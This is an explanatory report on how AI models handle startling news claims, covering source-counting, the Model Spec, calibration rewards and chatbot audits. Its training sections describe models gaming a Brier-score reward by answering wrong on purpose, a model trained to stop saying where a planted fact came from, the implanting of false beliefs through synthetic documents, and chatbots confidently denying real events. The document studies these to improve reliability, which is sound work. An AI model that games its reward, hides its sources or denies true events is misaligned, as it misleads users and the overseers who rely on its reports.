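Suppose a user tells an assistant that a country's prime minister resigned this morning. The model's training ended eleven months ago. A search returns seven articles, one from a news agency and six that rewrite the agency's report.

The claim contradicts the model's information about who holds the office, but that information may be out of date. If prime ministers change every five years on average, there is about a one-in-six chance that somebody else took over during those eleven months. So the assistant also has to check who was prime minister yesterday. Otherwise it may mistake the agency's report for a hoax because the name is unfamiliar.

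Next, the assistant opens the articles. The six rewrites credit the agency or use the same quotations, and none adds new reporting, so they all count as one source. The strength of that source depends on how the agency got its information. On the same five-year average, and counting every departure as a resignation, the chance that a prime minister resigns on a given day is about 1 in 1,800. The frequencies in this table are rough guesses.

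| What the agency's report relies on | Chance of such a report if she resigned | Chance of such a report if she did not | Odds that she resigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her televised statement | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | about 49 to 1 |
| One unnamed party official | 30% | 1 in 10,000 | about 1.6 to 1 |

The six rewrites don't change either figure. The user's message may not change them either, since the user could have read the same report. The assistant can ask whether they did.

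If the agency quotes a televised statement, its report alone is enough. The assistant can answer that she resigned this morning, name the agency and mention the broadcast. A strict two-source rule would wrongly make the assistant wait for a second source.

If the agency quotes only an unnamed official, the report has about a 62% probability of being true, and the assistant should attribute the claim. It could write, "One news agency reports that she has resigned, citing an unnamed party official. The other six articles I found repeat that report." It should then look for a second origin, such as the prime minister's office or a broadcaster with its own reporter in the capital. If her office has published nothing after ten minutes, that is weak evidence against the report. If it has still published nothing by evening, the evidence is much stronger, because governments rarely leave a real resignation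 unconfirmed all day.

Suppose she appears in parliament at noon and denies the report. If the user is still in the conversation, the assistant should open with a labeled correction, much as AP does, rather than just switch to the new version. Reaching a user who has left is harder. A company could keep a list of unconfirmed claims its assistant has passed on and notify users when one proves false, but this would mean storing what people asked about.

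### What OpenAI's Model Spec covers

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, already covers some of this. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest version on 29 October 2026, which reorganises the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of them, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The detailed wording of October 2025 is therefore still a useful guide, although individual sentences may have changed.

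In that version, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm. It lists outdated information among the causes of uncertainty. It also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture falls into the last category.

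A ranking alone can't determine when to hedge, because that depends on how far apart the outcomes are. If they score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points, a confident answer beats a hedged one on average whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a hedged wrong answer instead scores −2 and a confident wrong answer −10, a confident answer beats a hedged one only when the chance of being right is above about 89%, and a hedged answer beats no answer only above 67%. Anyone who turns the ranking into a training reward has to choose those scores.

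OpenAI wants an assistant that "lacks sufficient confidence in its response" to use a tool, hedge, or explain that it can't answer confidently. In one example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The approved reply begins with a web search. OpenAI rejects a reply that gives the 2022 census figure as the current population, because that figure is probably out of date.

This covers much of steps 2 and 3, but it depends on the model noticing that it is unsure. An assistant most needs to search when it is confident and out of date, as ChatGPT seems to have been in January. A better rule would be to search whenever a user's claim contradicts a fact that people could have changed, however sure the assistant is.

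The sycophancy rule raises a similar problem. Sycophancy means agreeing with users to please them, and under the 2025 text the assistant should not change its stance "solely to agree with the user". In one of the text's examples, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the assistant briefly restates the scientific consensus and declines to argue. That is right for a stable fact, but carelessly applied to news, the same rule would excuse ChatGPT for refusing to change its answer about Maduro. The word "solely" leaves the assistant free to reconsider when a user provides something it can check, such as the names of four outlets that reported the claim, rather than just repeating the claim more angrily.

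In the example closest to newsroom practice, a user asks why Acme Company wants to acquire XYZ Corporation, taking for granted that it does. In the approved answer, the assistant attributes that claim to "reports" and adds that neither company has confirmed it. An AP editor would want to know whose reports they were and how many separate sources they came from. Still, answering WIRED's question about Maduro this way would have been far better than saying "That didn't happen."

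None of these passages mentions surprising news. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a more relevant change on 18 August 2026, when the company clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". The difference matters because an assistant should deny a false premise but withhold judgment on an unsupported one. The notes don't give the new wording. The main additions in October concern context, human oversight and human agency, so an assistant probably still has to rely on general rules about uncertainty and premises when it responds to startling news.

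Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. The older examples about Paraguay and the capital of Australia have the same weakness. A more useful example would compare the claim that Maduro was captured with the claim that Trump died of rabies, and show why the right answers differ.

He also quotes a rule that OpenAI's models, unless explicitly instructed otherwise, should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task shows signs of being a simulation or an evaluation. The rule covers only actions, but a similar one for evidence such as search results would address Gemini's tendency to treat news from 2026 as part of a test.

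The Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models in public use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured the gap with 596 test prompts, using GPT-5 Thinking to grade the answers. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, which graded its own answers, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. The prompts describe simple everyday situations and cover 225 points, with fewer than three prompts for each, so a model could score well on them and still handle startling news badly.

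### Confirmed, debunked and unresolved

In July 2024 a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump. Hours later, ChatGPT was describing the shooting as rumour and misinformation, according to CJR's *AI companies have a news problem* (2024). The shooting was real, but false and unproven claims about it were also spreading. Within a week, half of a representative sample of Americans had heard that the attack was staged, and 11% believed it. The gunman's motive was unknown. An assistant that gave one verdict on the whole story would have been partly wrong.

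*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations about this attack and about the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants were American adults who already suspected a conspiracy. Each described their theory, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and was randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first group discussed the theory with a model that had instructions to reduce their belief, and those instructions sorted the facts into confirmed, debunked and unresolved. The second group read a fixed list of the known facts, and the third chatted with the model about something unrelated. Everyone then rated their belief again.

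| | Trump, 2024 | Kirk, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 472 | 1,042 |
| Days after the event | 3 to 11 | 6 to 8 |
| Extra fall in belief, compared with the unrelated chat | 7.0 points | 7.5 points |
| Extra fall in belief, compared with the list of facts | 5.6 points | 6.5 points |

The conversations worked better than the list even though very little was known about Trump's attacker. The model adapted to the shortage of facts by arguing from logic and evidence in a smaller share of its sentences than in earlier conversations about long-established conspiracy theories (9.7 percentage points less). Larger shares urged caution while so much was unknown (7.2 points more), pointed to credible sources (6.2) or asked questions that invited reflection (5.2). The conversations about the Trump shooting did not clearly raise trust in the official explanation, perhaps because there hardly was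 one yet. The Kirk conversations raised it by 5.1 points compared with the unrelated chat.

The longer-term results are mixed. When police caught another armed man on Trump's property two months later, people who had discussed the first attack with the model had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth. A month after the Kirk conversations, Costello and colleagues found no clear effect on beliefs about a newer attack, on a Michigan church. General belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower, which was barely statistically significant.

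This suggests that an assistant can admit how little is known and still be persuasive, which is encouraging for holding. But the experiments measured persuasion, not accuracy. The model had instructions to lower belief, and it would presumably have argued just as hard against a suspicion that later proved correct. The experiments also can't show whether sorting the facts into three categories helped, because no comparison group talked to a debunking model that didn't use them.

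The categories would still suit an assistant's working notes in step 4. In the resignation example, "an agency reported it" is confirmed and "she resigned" is unresolved. Every entry, including the debunked ones, needs an origin and a time, because a debunking can be wrong. On the night of the Poland explosion, an assistant that believed the Ukrainian foreign minister would have listed the most likely explanation as "debunked".

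### The published case for two sources

Stack Overflow's *What can 500 years of journalism teach developers about AI trustworthiness?* argues for building newsroom rules into the software around a language model. According to the article, a model has no built-in way to mark whether a claim came from a retrieved page or from training, so "Company X reported profits rose" can turn into "Profits rose". Reporters avoid this by attributing every claim and finding a second source for the important ones. The article proposes software that stores a source with each claim, counts the retrieved documents that independently support it, and marks a claim with only one supporting document as uncertain. Developers would set the minimum number of supporting documents.

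A check in software has an advantage over a written policy because people in a hurry can't skip it. AP's editors knew the second-source rule and asked about it, but still published without a second source.

A program that only compares a claim with the text of each document would find seven that support the resignation. Metales and colleagues found in a simulation that recognising copies helps only partly. A fixed minimum number of sources also doesn't account for how likely the claim was to begin with, so it is too strict for a café's opening hours and too lax for a president's death. The software should count original sources, and it should require stronger evidence when a claim is less probable or an error would do more harm.

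The article also recommends identifying and checking the assumptions in a user's question before the model answers. If an assumption has too little support, the assistant asks for clarification. Asking would have been much better than denying the raid on Caracas. But the check depends on having current documents, and Perplexity's system flagged the question about the raid as likely fraud.

The article would also require stronger evidence to confirm a user's belief than to contradict it, because training tends to make models too agreeable. Stack Overflow cites a study in which some models went along with every medically illogical request. The rule makes sense when a user wants approval for a dangerous dose. For news, it would make models wrongly deny more real events, since a user who mentions an event has often just learned of it. Developers would do better to measure how strongly a particular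 model tends to agree on each kind of question and correct for that.

### Where an assistant differs from an editor

An editor must decide whether to print one version for everybody, while an assistant answers one person and can say that something is probably true, so a threshold may seem too crude for an assistant. If it is 62% confident that the resignation happened, it can mention the report and explain its doubts.

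This freedom is a good reason to deny less and attribute more. But a stated degree of belief is useful only if it is accurate, and the models in Hu and colleagues' rumour experiment often expressed confidence without good reason. Under the 2025 Spec, assistants should also avoid percentages unless someone asks for them, so words such as "probably" have to cover a wide range. "One agency, citing one unnamed official" is more informative, and the user can check it. The answers are also less private than they seem. Like a publisher, a model may give the same false denial to thousands of people in a morning, but it has no corrections column.

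Users sometimes know things that no newspaper has reported. An assistant that accepted only published reports would have told Amos Root that he had not seen the Wright brothers fly. The assistant can't tell an honest eyewitness from a prankster, but it often doesn't need to. If a user reports smoke in a hotel corridor, advice on getting out is right if the report is true and does little harm if it is false. If the user asks for a public notice that the hotel is on fire, the assistant should be more careful because other people will act on the notice. It should ask the newsroom question, "How do you know that?", and attribute the account to the person who gave it. It should not tell users that they are confused about something they saw.

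A harder problem is that an assistant that relies on established outlets will repeat their mistakes and omissions. Someone also has to decide which outlets count as established. Anika Collier Navaroli, a former policy official at Twitter, recalls in CJR that staff there had no trouble with the Washington Post but struggled over Breitbart, Newsmax and the Epoch Times. Social media companies kept changing their criteria, applied them unevenly and mostly kept them from the public. She expects AI companies to face the same questions as they sign deals with news organisations, and wants those companies to hire trained journalists and give them real power to decide.

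Hiring journalists would probably help, though trained journalists approved the Poland alert. Under the procedure, an assistant relies less on a source's reputation and more on what the source could know about the event. It gives weight to a beekeeper who was in the field and little to an official who was an ocean away. It also treats a lack of coverage as evidence only where reporters would have known about the event, cared about it and been free to publish. Still, if every outlet with access to a war zone makes the same mistake, the assistant will probably repeat it, though it can attribute the claim so that users know who might be wrong.

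Checking also takes time and money. A search is worthwhile when the chance that it prevents an error, multiplied by the harm of that error, outweighs the time and money spent. Suppose a wrong answer about who governs a country is a hundred times as bad as a few seconds' delay. A search is then worthwhile if it prevents an error more than once in a hundred times. Eleven-month-old information about who is prime minister will be wrong about one time in six, so the assistant should clearly search.

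Opening and tracing seven articles is slower and costs more, so an assistant can save this step for claims that are both doubtful and important. Stack Overflow considers the added delay worthwhile in health, finance and legal products, where users often arrive with firm beliefs. A company that can't afford the search can still have its assistant hold, which costs almost nothing, though an assistant that held on every question would be useless.

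No amount of testimony should persuade an assistant that someone has built a perpetual-motion machine. The remaining objection is that a procedure that counts origins appears to let enough witnesses do so, but there is a limit to how much their agreement can add. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that fraud or a shared mistake would make every witness vouch for a machine that doesn't work. However many witnesses there are, their agreement can then raise the odds that the machine works by no more than about a thousand times, just as more handwriting examiners could not have shown that the Hitler diaries were genuine. If the odds start at 1 to a trillion, they stop at about 1 to a billion. The assistant can therefore deny the claim without searching. To reconsider, it would need another kind of evidence, such as many laboratories building the machine from published plans and measuring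 its output themselves.

Developers would have to keep this exception narrow. An assistant should deny a claim without checking only when it contradicts a well-tested law, and should search when it contradicts somebody's belief about what people can do. Such beliefs can sound like laws. Simon Newcomb's 1903 case against flying machines sounded like physics, but it was a judgment about what engineers could build, and it was out of date within two months. Similarly, "Nobody has proved this theorem" describes what mathematicians had done by a certain date, even though it sounds like mathematics.

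## Training a model to check surprising claims without denying true ones

A developer can write a checking procedure into an assistant's instructions, but an assistant that is already confident may not follow it. Training changes the model's default behaviour. It also strengthens any behaviour that scores well on the training examples, including behaviour the developer did not want.

If a developer collects only hoaxes as examples of startling claims, a model can get a perfect score by denying every startling claim without checking it. That model will also deny reports of a real coup. Training a model to use retrieved pages can cause the opposite error. If the correct answer is always in the supplied text, the model is rewarded for repeating whatever the text says, and it will repeat false claims too, such as a hoax report that the president has died of rabies.

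### What one-sided training does

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tried both kinds of one-sided training. They had two small models debate trivia questions and recorded which replies led towards right answers. They used these debates to build one training set of replies that resisted wrong arguments, another of replies that accepted right ones, and a balanced set containing both. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B on new debates.

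| Training | Kept a right answer against a wrong argument | Gave up a wrong answer for the right one | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

After resist-only training, the model accepted only about one correction in seven. It also didn't keep more of its right answers, apparently because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. In the smaller Mistral-7B, the same training raised the share of right answers kept from 25% to 65%, as intended, but lowered the share of corrections accepted from 66% to 22%.

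In a separate test that used only false arguments, the untrained Llama model adopted the misinformation 61% of the time, the balanced model 23% and the resist-only model 15%. A developer who relied on that test would have picked the resist-only model, which was the worst of the four overall.

Balanced training on trivia probably isn't enough for news. The researchers could predict 96% of a smaller balanced model's decisions from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the rival one. It mostly adopted whichever answer it rated more probable. That works for trivia, because the model's pretraining data usually includes something about the subject. It would fail for the capture of Maduro, because the pretraining data made the true answer look implausible. The training examples therefore have to include subjects on which the model's probabilities are no guide to the truth.

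Fixed rules about retrieved text have a similar weakness. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested models on the same questions with right, wrong or missing background facts. Methods that relied on the supplied text did well when it was right, and methods that relied on the model's memory did well when the text was wrong, but neither did well in both cases. Measuring how strongly the text and the memory disagreed didn't help, because a disagreement doesn't show which is wrong.

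### Building matched pairs

Pairs of claims that look equally surprising, one true and one false, can be used to train a model as well as test it. In one pair, two finance ministers are each said to have resigned overnight after losing a vote, but only one of them did. Both claims date from after the model's training cutoff. Each comes with web pages saved as they were when someone made the claim, so a search can't turn up later corrections. The model receives the date, its training cutoff and a search tool.

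Developers can measure how surprising each claim is by asking the model to estimate its probability before seeing any pages. They can then pair true claims with false ones that the model rated about equally probable, so that it can't succeed by judging how plausible a claim sounds.

The training pairs should block other shortcuts too. If every false claim had one origin and every true claim had three, the model would learn to judge claims by counting their origins. Some pairs should therefore include a false claim backed by several officials, as in the Poland explosion, or a true one with a single obscure witness, as with Amos Root. Sensational wording and famous outlets should appear equally often in true and false claims. A few pairs should have identical evidence at the time, with one claim later proving true and the other false, so that the best available answer to both is to hold off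 on a verdict.

The false claims should come from real hoaxes and mistakes where possible. A model trained on machine-written fakes might learn to recognise the machine's style, or start treating unfamiliar search results as simulated, as Gemini did.

This design is a proposal. The closest thing researchers have tested is the balanced debates of 2024, which involved no news and no searching.

### Scoring a stated probability

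Rewarding a model only for correct verdicts does not train it to report how confident it is. Scoring it with the Brier score does. This score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with a true claim counted as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better.

If 30% of a group of claims turn out to be true, a model that states 0.3 each time gets a penalty of 0.7² = 0.49 on each true claim and 0.3² = 0.09 on each false one. Its average penalty is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. A model that flatly denies every claim gets a penalty of 1 on each true claim and 0 on each false one, for an average of 0.30. A model that says "fifty-fifty" every time averages 0.25, which is also worse than the honest estimate.

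In general, stating *q* when the real frequency is *p* adds (*q* − *p*)² to the average penalty. Stating *p* therefore always gives the lowest average penalty, but sometimes only by a small margin. For claims that are true 1% of the time, flat denial (stating 0) adds only 0.0001 to the penalty for stating 0.01. The Brier score thus gives a model almost no incentive to stop denying very unlikely claims, and startling claims are often very unlikely.

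Matched pairs help with this because half of their startling claims are true, so a model that denies them all receives an average penalty of 0.50. But the pairs also distort the model's prior. Suppose one in a hundred of the startling claims users bring is true. After one report with a likelihood ratio of 100, the model should give the claim about even odds. If the pairs have taught it that half of such claims are true, its estimate will be 99%. Developers could correct for this by giving false claims 99 times the weight in the score. Or they could use the pairs to teach checking, then adjust the model's stated probabilities using an ordinary sample of users' claims.

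Most published work on rewarding calibration concerns a model's confidence in its own answers. The Brier score has a loophole here, because a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that models learn to do this. When a small Qwen model was trained on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero.

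The remedy is to add a point for a right answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this combined reward RLCR, and *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same formula, with the model also stating its confidence during its reasoning. The Brier score can't be weighted too heavily relative to that point. If the model has a chance *p* of being right and reports it honestly, its average reward is *p* − *k* × *p*(1 − *p*), where *k* is the weight on the Brier score. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. For a question the model would get right 30% of the time, an honest attempt earns 0.09 if *k* is 1 but −0.12 if *k* is 2, so when *k* is 2 the model gets a higher reward for answering wrong on purpose.

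Tan and colleagues saw this happen on questions from which they had removed some of the source material. When the weight went from 1 to 2, the model's accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 20% to 10% on the hard ones. Sometimes the model just answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

A model can't use this trick on a claim about the news, because it can't influence whether the minister resigned. The plain Brier score is therefore safer for the probability of a claim than for confidence in an answer. But an assistant usually has to give both. If a user asks why the minister resigned, the developer needs one score for the probability that she resigned and another for the explanation.

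### Paying for searches and for tracing

The Brier score can also help determine whether a search is worth making. Before searching, the claims that are true 30% of the time carry an expected penalty of 0.21 each. If a search leaves the model at a justified 2% or 98%, the expected penalty falls to about 0.02. The search is worth making if the penalty the developer sets for its time and money is smaller than that 0.19 reduction.

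*Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) scores searches in a similar way. A search's score is the difference between how reliable the conclusion seems with the retrieved evidence and without it. The model also gets credit for not searching if the conclusion already seems reliable enough. *SAAS* (2026) instead penalizes every search on questions the model can answer unaided, but only excess searches on questions that need searching. These penalties apply only when the final answer is right, so a model can't improve its score by skipping a search and getting the answer wrong.

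Both methods could train a model to rely on outdated memory for news. Shortly after its cutoff, a model can still correctly answer from memory who governs Venezuela, so training would mark a search for that as unnecessary. The model may then keep skipping the search long after the answer has changed. A score based on apparent reliability has the same problem, because a model can assign high confidence to an outdated fact.

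Training a model on claims from after its cutoff should help. If there is a one-in-three chance that an office has a new holder, a model that always denies the change receives an average penalty of 0.33, compared with about 0.02 if it does a good search first. The model may be confident enough to expect no benefit from searching, but it would repeatedly score better when it searched. That should teach it to search on questions about office-holders in general, although none of these studies tested this.

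Rewarding a model for tracing reports to their origins is also untested in the published work on these methods. It should be fairly easy to score, because wire stories usually carry a credit and developers know the origin of any copies they make themselves. The model would group pages by origin and lose marks both for putting copies of the same report in different groups and for putting separate reports in the same group. If it lost marks only for the first error, it would learn to group everything under one source.

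### When the right behaviour is too rare to learn

Developers often teach habits like these by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the ones that earn the most reward. Training can't strengthen something the model never tries. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this in a toy world where they could calculate the ideal belief exactly.

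Their small models played text puzzles in which a key normally opens a chest. The key fails one time in five by chance, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. If 5% of locks have changed, one failure should raise the probability of a changed lock to 21%, and two failures to 57%. A good player therefore switches to the hammer after the key fails twice.

Before reinforcement learning, the models gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly the ideal probabilities. Afterwards, the figures were 10% and 77%. The models made better decisions, but their probabilities no longer matched the evidence, because the reward depended only on getting out of the room. An assistant rewarded only for correct verdicts may change in the same way, which is another reason to score its stated probability separately.

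The researchers then made the switch to the hammer rarer in the games the models had first learned from. When it appeared in 1 in 23 decisions after two failures, models learned to switch in 9 of 10 training runs with small groups of attempts. When it appeared in 1 in 232 or less often, models learned to switch in none of 90 runs, and training made the switch even rarer. The method compares several attempts at the same problem, so a model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. A run needed about 35 groups with at least one successful switch for the model to have an even chance of learning to switch.

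Suppose an assistant successfully checks a startling true claim in only one attempt out of 1,000 and denies it in the rest. Only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts would then contain a success, so collecting 35 groups with a success would take about 2,200 groups. If an instruction to search raises the success rate to one in ten, about 43 groups are enough. The figure of 35 comes from models thousands of times smaller than a commercial assistant, so only the comparison matters here. The comparison suggests showing the model worked examples of checking before reinforcing anything.

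In the toy world, runs that learned to switch usually learned to do so for all nine rules in the test, and one run learned it for a rule on which it had never tried the hammer. If checking generalizes in the same way, developers won't need a matched pair for every kind of news.

A model trained on a mix of examples may learn some kinds better than others. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ReCon*, trained models to handle conflicts between retrieved documents and conflicts between the documents and the model's memory. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned the two kinds one after the other, it did better on whichever came second. Ordinary mixed training scored 78 out of 100 on conflicts between documents and 74 on conflicts with memory. They then tracked how much the model was learning from each kind and gave it extra attempts at the weaker one, which raised the scores to 82 and 83.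 A developer using matched pairs could similarly track true and false claims separately, since a single average might not show that a model was learning only to deny.

### Writing beliefs into a model

Some researchers have changed a model's background evidence directly, through synthetic-document fine-tuning. They have a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a chosen fact for granted, then train the target model further on those documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Believe It or Not* to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, with 40,000 documents for each.

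They measured how deeply the model held a fact by testing whether it used the fact in related tasks, whether it defended the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements. For instance, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F had to write software for a smart oven and answer a second model that disputed that temperature.

Slocum and colleagues sorted their facts into four categories by how much each fact conflicts with a model's existing knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used the same categories in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, and the examples in the table are from that paper.

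| Category | False fact | What opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Light travels slower than sound in air | Basic knowledge |
| Subtle | Newton first stated his second law as F = ma | Expert knowledge |
| Before the cutoff | The Higgs boson announced in 2012 had a mass of 122.5 GeV | The record of a real event |
| After the cutoff | In March 2026, physicists found a force that acts only on very fast particles | No text from the time |

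The last category mixes recency with implausibility. No training text contradicts a discovery made after the cutoff, but finding a new fundamental force would astonish any physicist, whenever it happened. The capture of Maduro was similarly startling.

Implanted facts lasted unless they were egregiously false. The model used them in its work, defended them in debate, and kept them when told it had been trained on something false. For the most plausible facts, the researchers found no simple difference between the model's internal activity for implanted facts and for genuine knowledge. Extra reasoning made almost no difference in a second model, which rarely changed its answer once it had reached one. If outdated facts behave like implanted ones, an assistant needs outside evidence to check whether Maduro is in power, because telling it to think harder won't help much.

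Beliefs in egregious falsehoods were more fragile. A model that had learned a false law of gravity used it in physics problems, but could still identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. An editor would welcome this resistance to false claims about basic physics, but planted falsehoods are usually more plausible.

Sutradhar and Roger went further and tried to make one model believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in the tag. On simple questions about tagged facts it had never seen, the model's belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after ten thousand, suggesting that general credulity is quite easy to teach.

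They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. The original model often went along with a tagged fact too, but it nearly always gave the source, as a newsroom would want. The training therefore turned attributed claims into bare assertions. Trained models also invented support for the false facts. One that gave 1995 as the year of Apple's founding explained away the company's own history page by making up a rebranding campaign, much as ChatGPT made up reasons for its users' "confusion".

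Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag. This raised the belief rate further but made it harder to interpret, because a model can earn the reward by believing the fact or by learning not to say where it came from, and either would raise the rate. They also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the model's internal activity, which they had not trained against. These words appeared for false facts in the original model but hardly at all in the trained models, which is better evidence of belief than the answers alone.

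The same thing could happen with a newsroom-style reward. If a developer rewards the phrase "two independent sources confirm", the model may learn to use the phrase without learning to check. Developers should therefore judge the result by a different measure from the one they used in training.

Training also made the models more likely to treat invented things as real. Before training, the model gave invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, a 0.8% probability of being real. The average was 34% in models that had each learned one false fact from synthetic documents, and 12% in the model trained to believe the tag. A developer who used synthetic documents to update an assistant on recent news would want to check that the assistant hadn't become more likely to accept unrelated false claims.

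### Learning what a date rules out

Teaching a model how dates limit what it can claim is a more lasting approach than updating facts one by one, which would never keep up with the news. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (May 2026), Ding, Wu and colleagues trained models to answer as if from an earlier date. If a user sets the date at May 2015 and asks about Twitter, the answer should leave out Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of the company.

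The same answer can be right for one date and wrong for another, so copying good answers doesn't teach a model the rule. Instead, the researchers had a stronger model critique candidate answers, point out any facts from after the stated date, and give a verdict. Smaller models learned to write these critiques and then answered new questions directly.

On questions about single events, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model originally revealed the later outcome 77% of the time. Training on ordinary answers cut this to 36%, and training on critiques cut it to 0.8%. A model that refused every question would also reveal nothing, so the second test, on encyclopaedia-style articles, is more reassuring. The share of facts in those articles that were too late fell from 22% to 14%, while accuracy rose from 62% to 66%. When the critiques checked whether facts were true but ignored their dates, the share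 of late facts returned to 22%.

This training teaches a model to withhold newer facts, but an assistant facing startling news has to doubt older ones. The critique format could probably be adapted to teach this, though that version is untested. The candidate answer might be "Maduro is in power, so this didn't happen", dated January 2026. The critique would explain that the model's information ends in September 2024 and can't rule out a change since then. Half the critiques should approve an old answer about something stable, such as the speed of light, or the model will learn to doubt everything it knows.

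### A briefing on how false claims persuade

Some of the benefit may be available without training. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, changed only the prompt, adding a briefing to it. They had analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages and grouped the persuasion strategies they found, such as borrowed authority, appeals to fear and hints of conspiracy. The briefing described these strategies, how common they were and which tended to occur together. It also included a reminder that a claim that uses them isn't necessarily false.

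GPT-4o-mini then rated how believable it found 40 true claims and 240 machine-written false ones, all about events after its cutoff, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without a briefing, it rated the true claims an average of 0.77 points higher than the false ones. Asking it to consider accuracy made no difference. The strategies alone widened the gap to 1.61 points, the reminder alone to 1.00, and the two together to 2.06. The full briefing raised its ratings of true claims and lowered its ratings of false ones.

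The reminder mattered even more for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the model received only the strategies, it rated true claims lower and false ones no lower, so the gap between them shrank from 0.88 points to 0.44. Like a training set made only of hoaxes, the strategies alone led it to doubt true claims. Adding the reminder widened the gap to 1.96 points.

People gained less from the full briefing, which made no statistically significant difference on average among 749 American adults. But it widened the gap by about 0.4 points on claims about unfamiliar topics, and belief in true claims stayed the same.

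A persuasion strategy is evidence of falsehood only to the extent that it appears more often in false claims than in true ones. About 65% of the claims in the collection appealed to authority, but fact-checkers mostly pick doubtful claims, and more than three-quarters of those they reviewed were false or misleading. We therefore can't tell from the collection how often ordinary true reports appeal to authority, and most news stories cite one. In the test, a language model wrote the false claims, while the researchers compiled the true ones from news outlets and official sources, so the briefed models may partly have been telling two writing styles apart.

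A forger can change the style of a false claim. In another test, Guo and colleagues gave the playbook to the model that wrote the false claims, and unbriefed models found the results somewhat more believable. The full briefing reduced believability by more than the playbook had raised it. Still, an assistant that judges only the wording has little evidence to use when a false story reads like ordinary journalism, as WKNA49's did.

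## Auditing how assistants treat surprising claims

A developer who has trained an assistant to check startling news needs to test whether the training worked, and outsiders want independent evidence. Several organisations have therefore audited assistants with questions whose answers the auditors already knew. The best-known audits use only false claims, so they measure how often an assistant repeats a falsehood but rarely detect when it denies something true.

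### More answers, more falsehoods

NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites for reliability, audits the leading chatbots every month. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts take ten false claims that are spreading online and test every chatbot on each claim in three ways. They ask about the claim neutrally, ask for details as if it were true, and try to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. An answer passes if it refutes the claim and fails if it repeats the claim, even with a warning, or declines to judge it.

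| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Refuted the claim | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) emphasised the top row. But the chatbots' failure rate fell from 49% to 35% under NewsGuard's broader definition, which also counts not answering as a failure, as NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged in its press release. Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters more depends on how bad a false answer is compared with no answer. The two years are equally bad if a false answer is about 1.8 times as bad as no answer. Most editors would probably consider a false answer worse than that and conclude that the chatbots had got worse.

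NewsGuard attributes the change to web search. Chatbots that used to mention their training cutoff or decline to comment now search for an answer and sometimes find a planted one. This explanation is plausible, and luck can hardly explain refusals falling from 31% to zero. The rise in false answers is less certain. The overall failure rate was 40% in June 2025 and 25% in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), which suggests that July had fewer fast-moving stories. Every chatbot faces the same ten claims, so adding chatbots doesn't average out an unusually hard or easy month. If the failure rates for individual claims have a standard deviation of 28 points, the average for ten claims will typically be off by about 9 points and the difference between two months by about 12 or 13, which makes a rise of 17 points suggestive but not conclusive.

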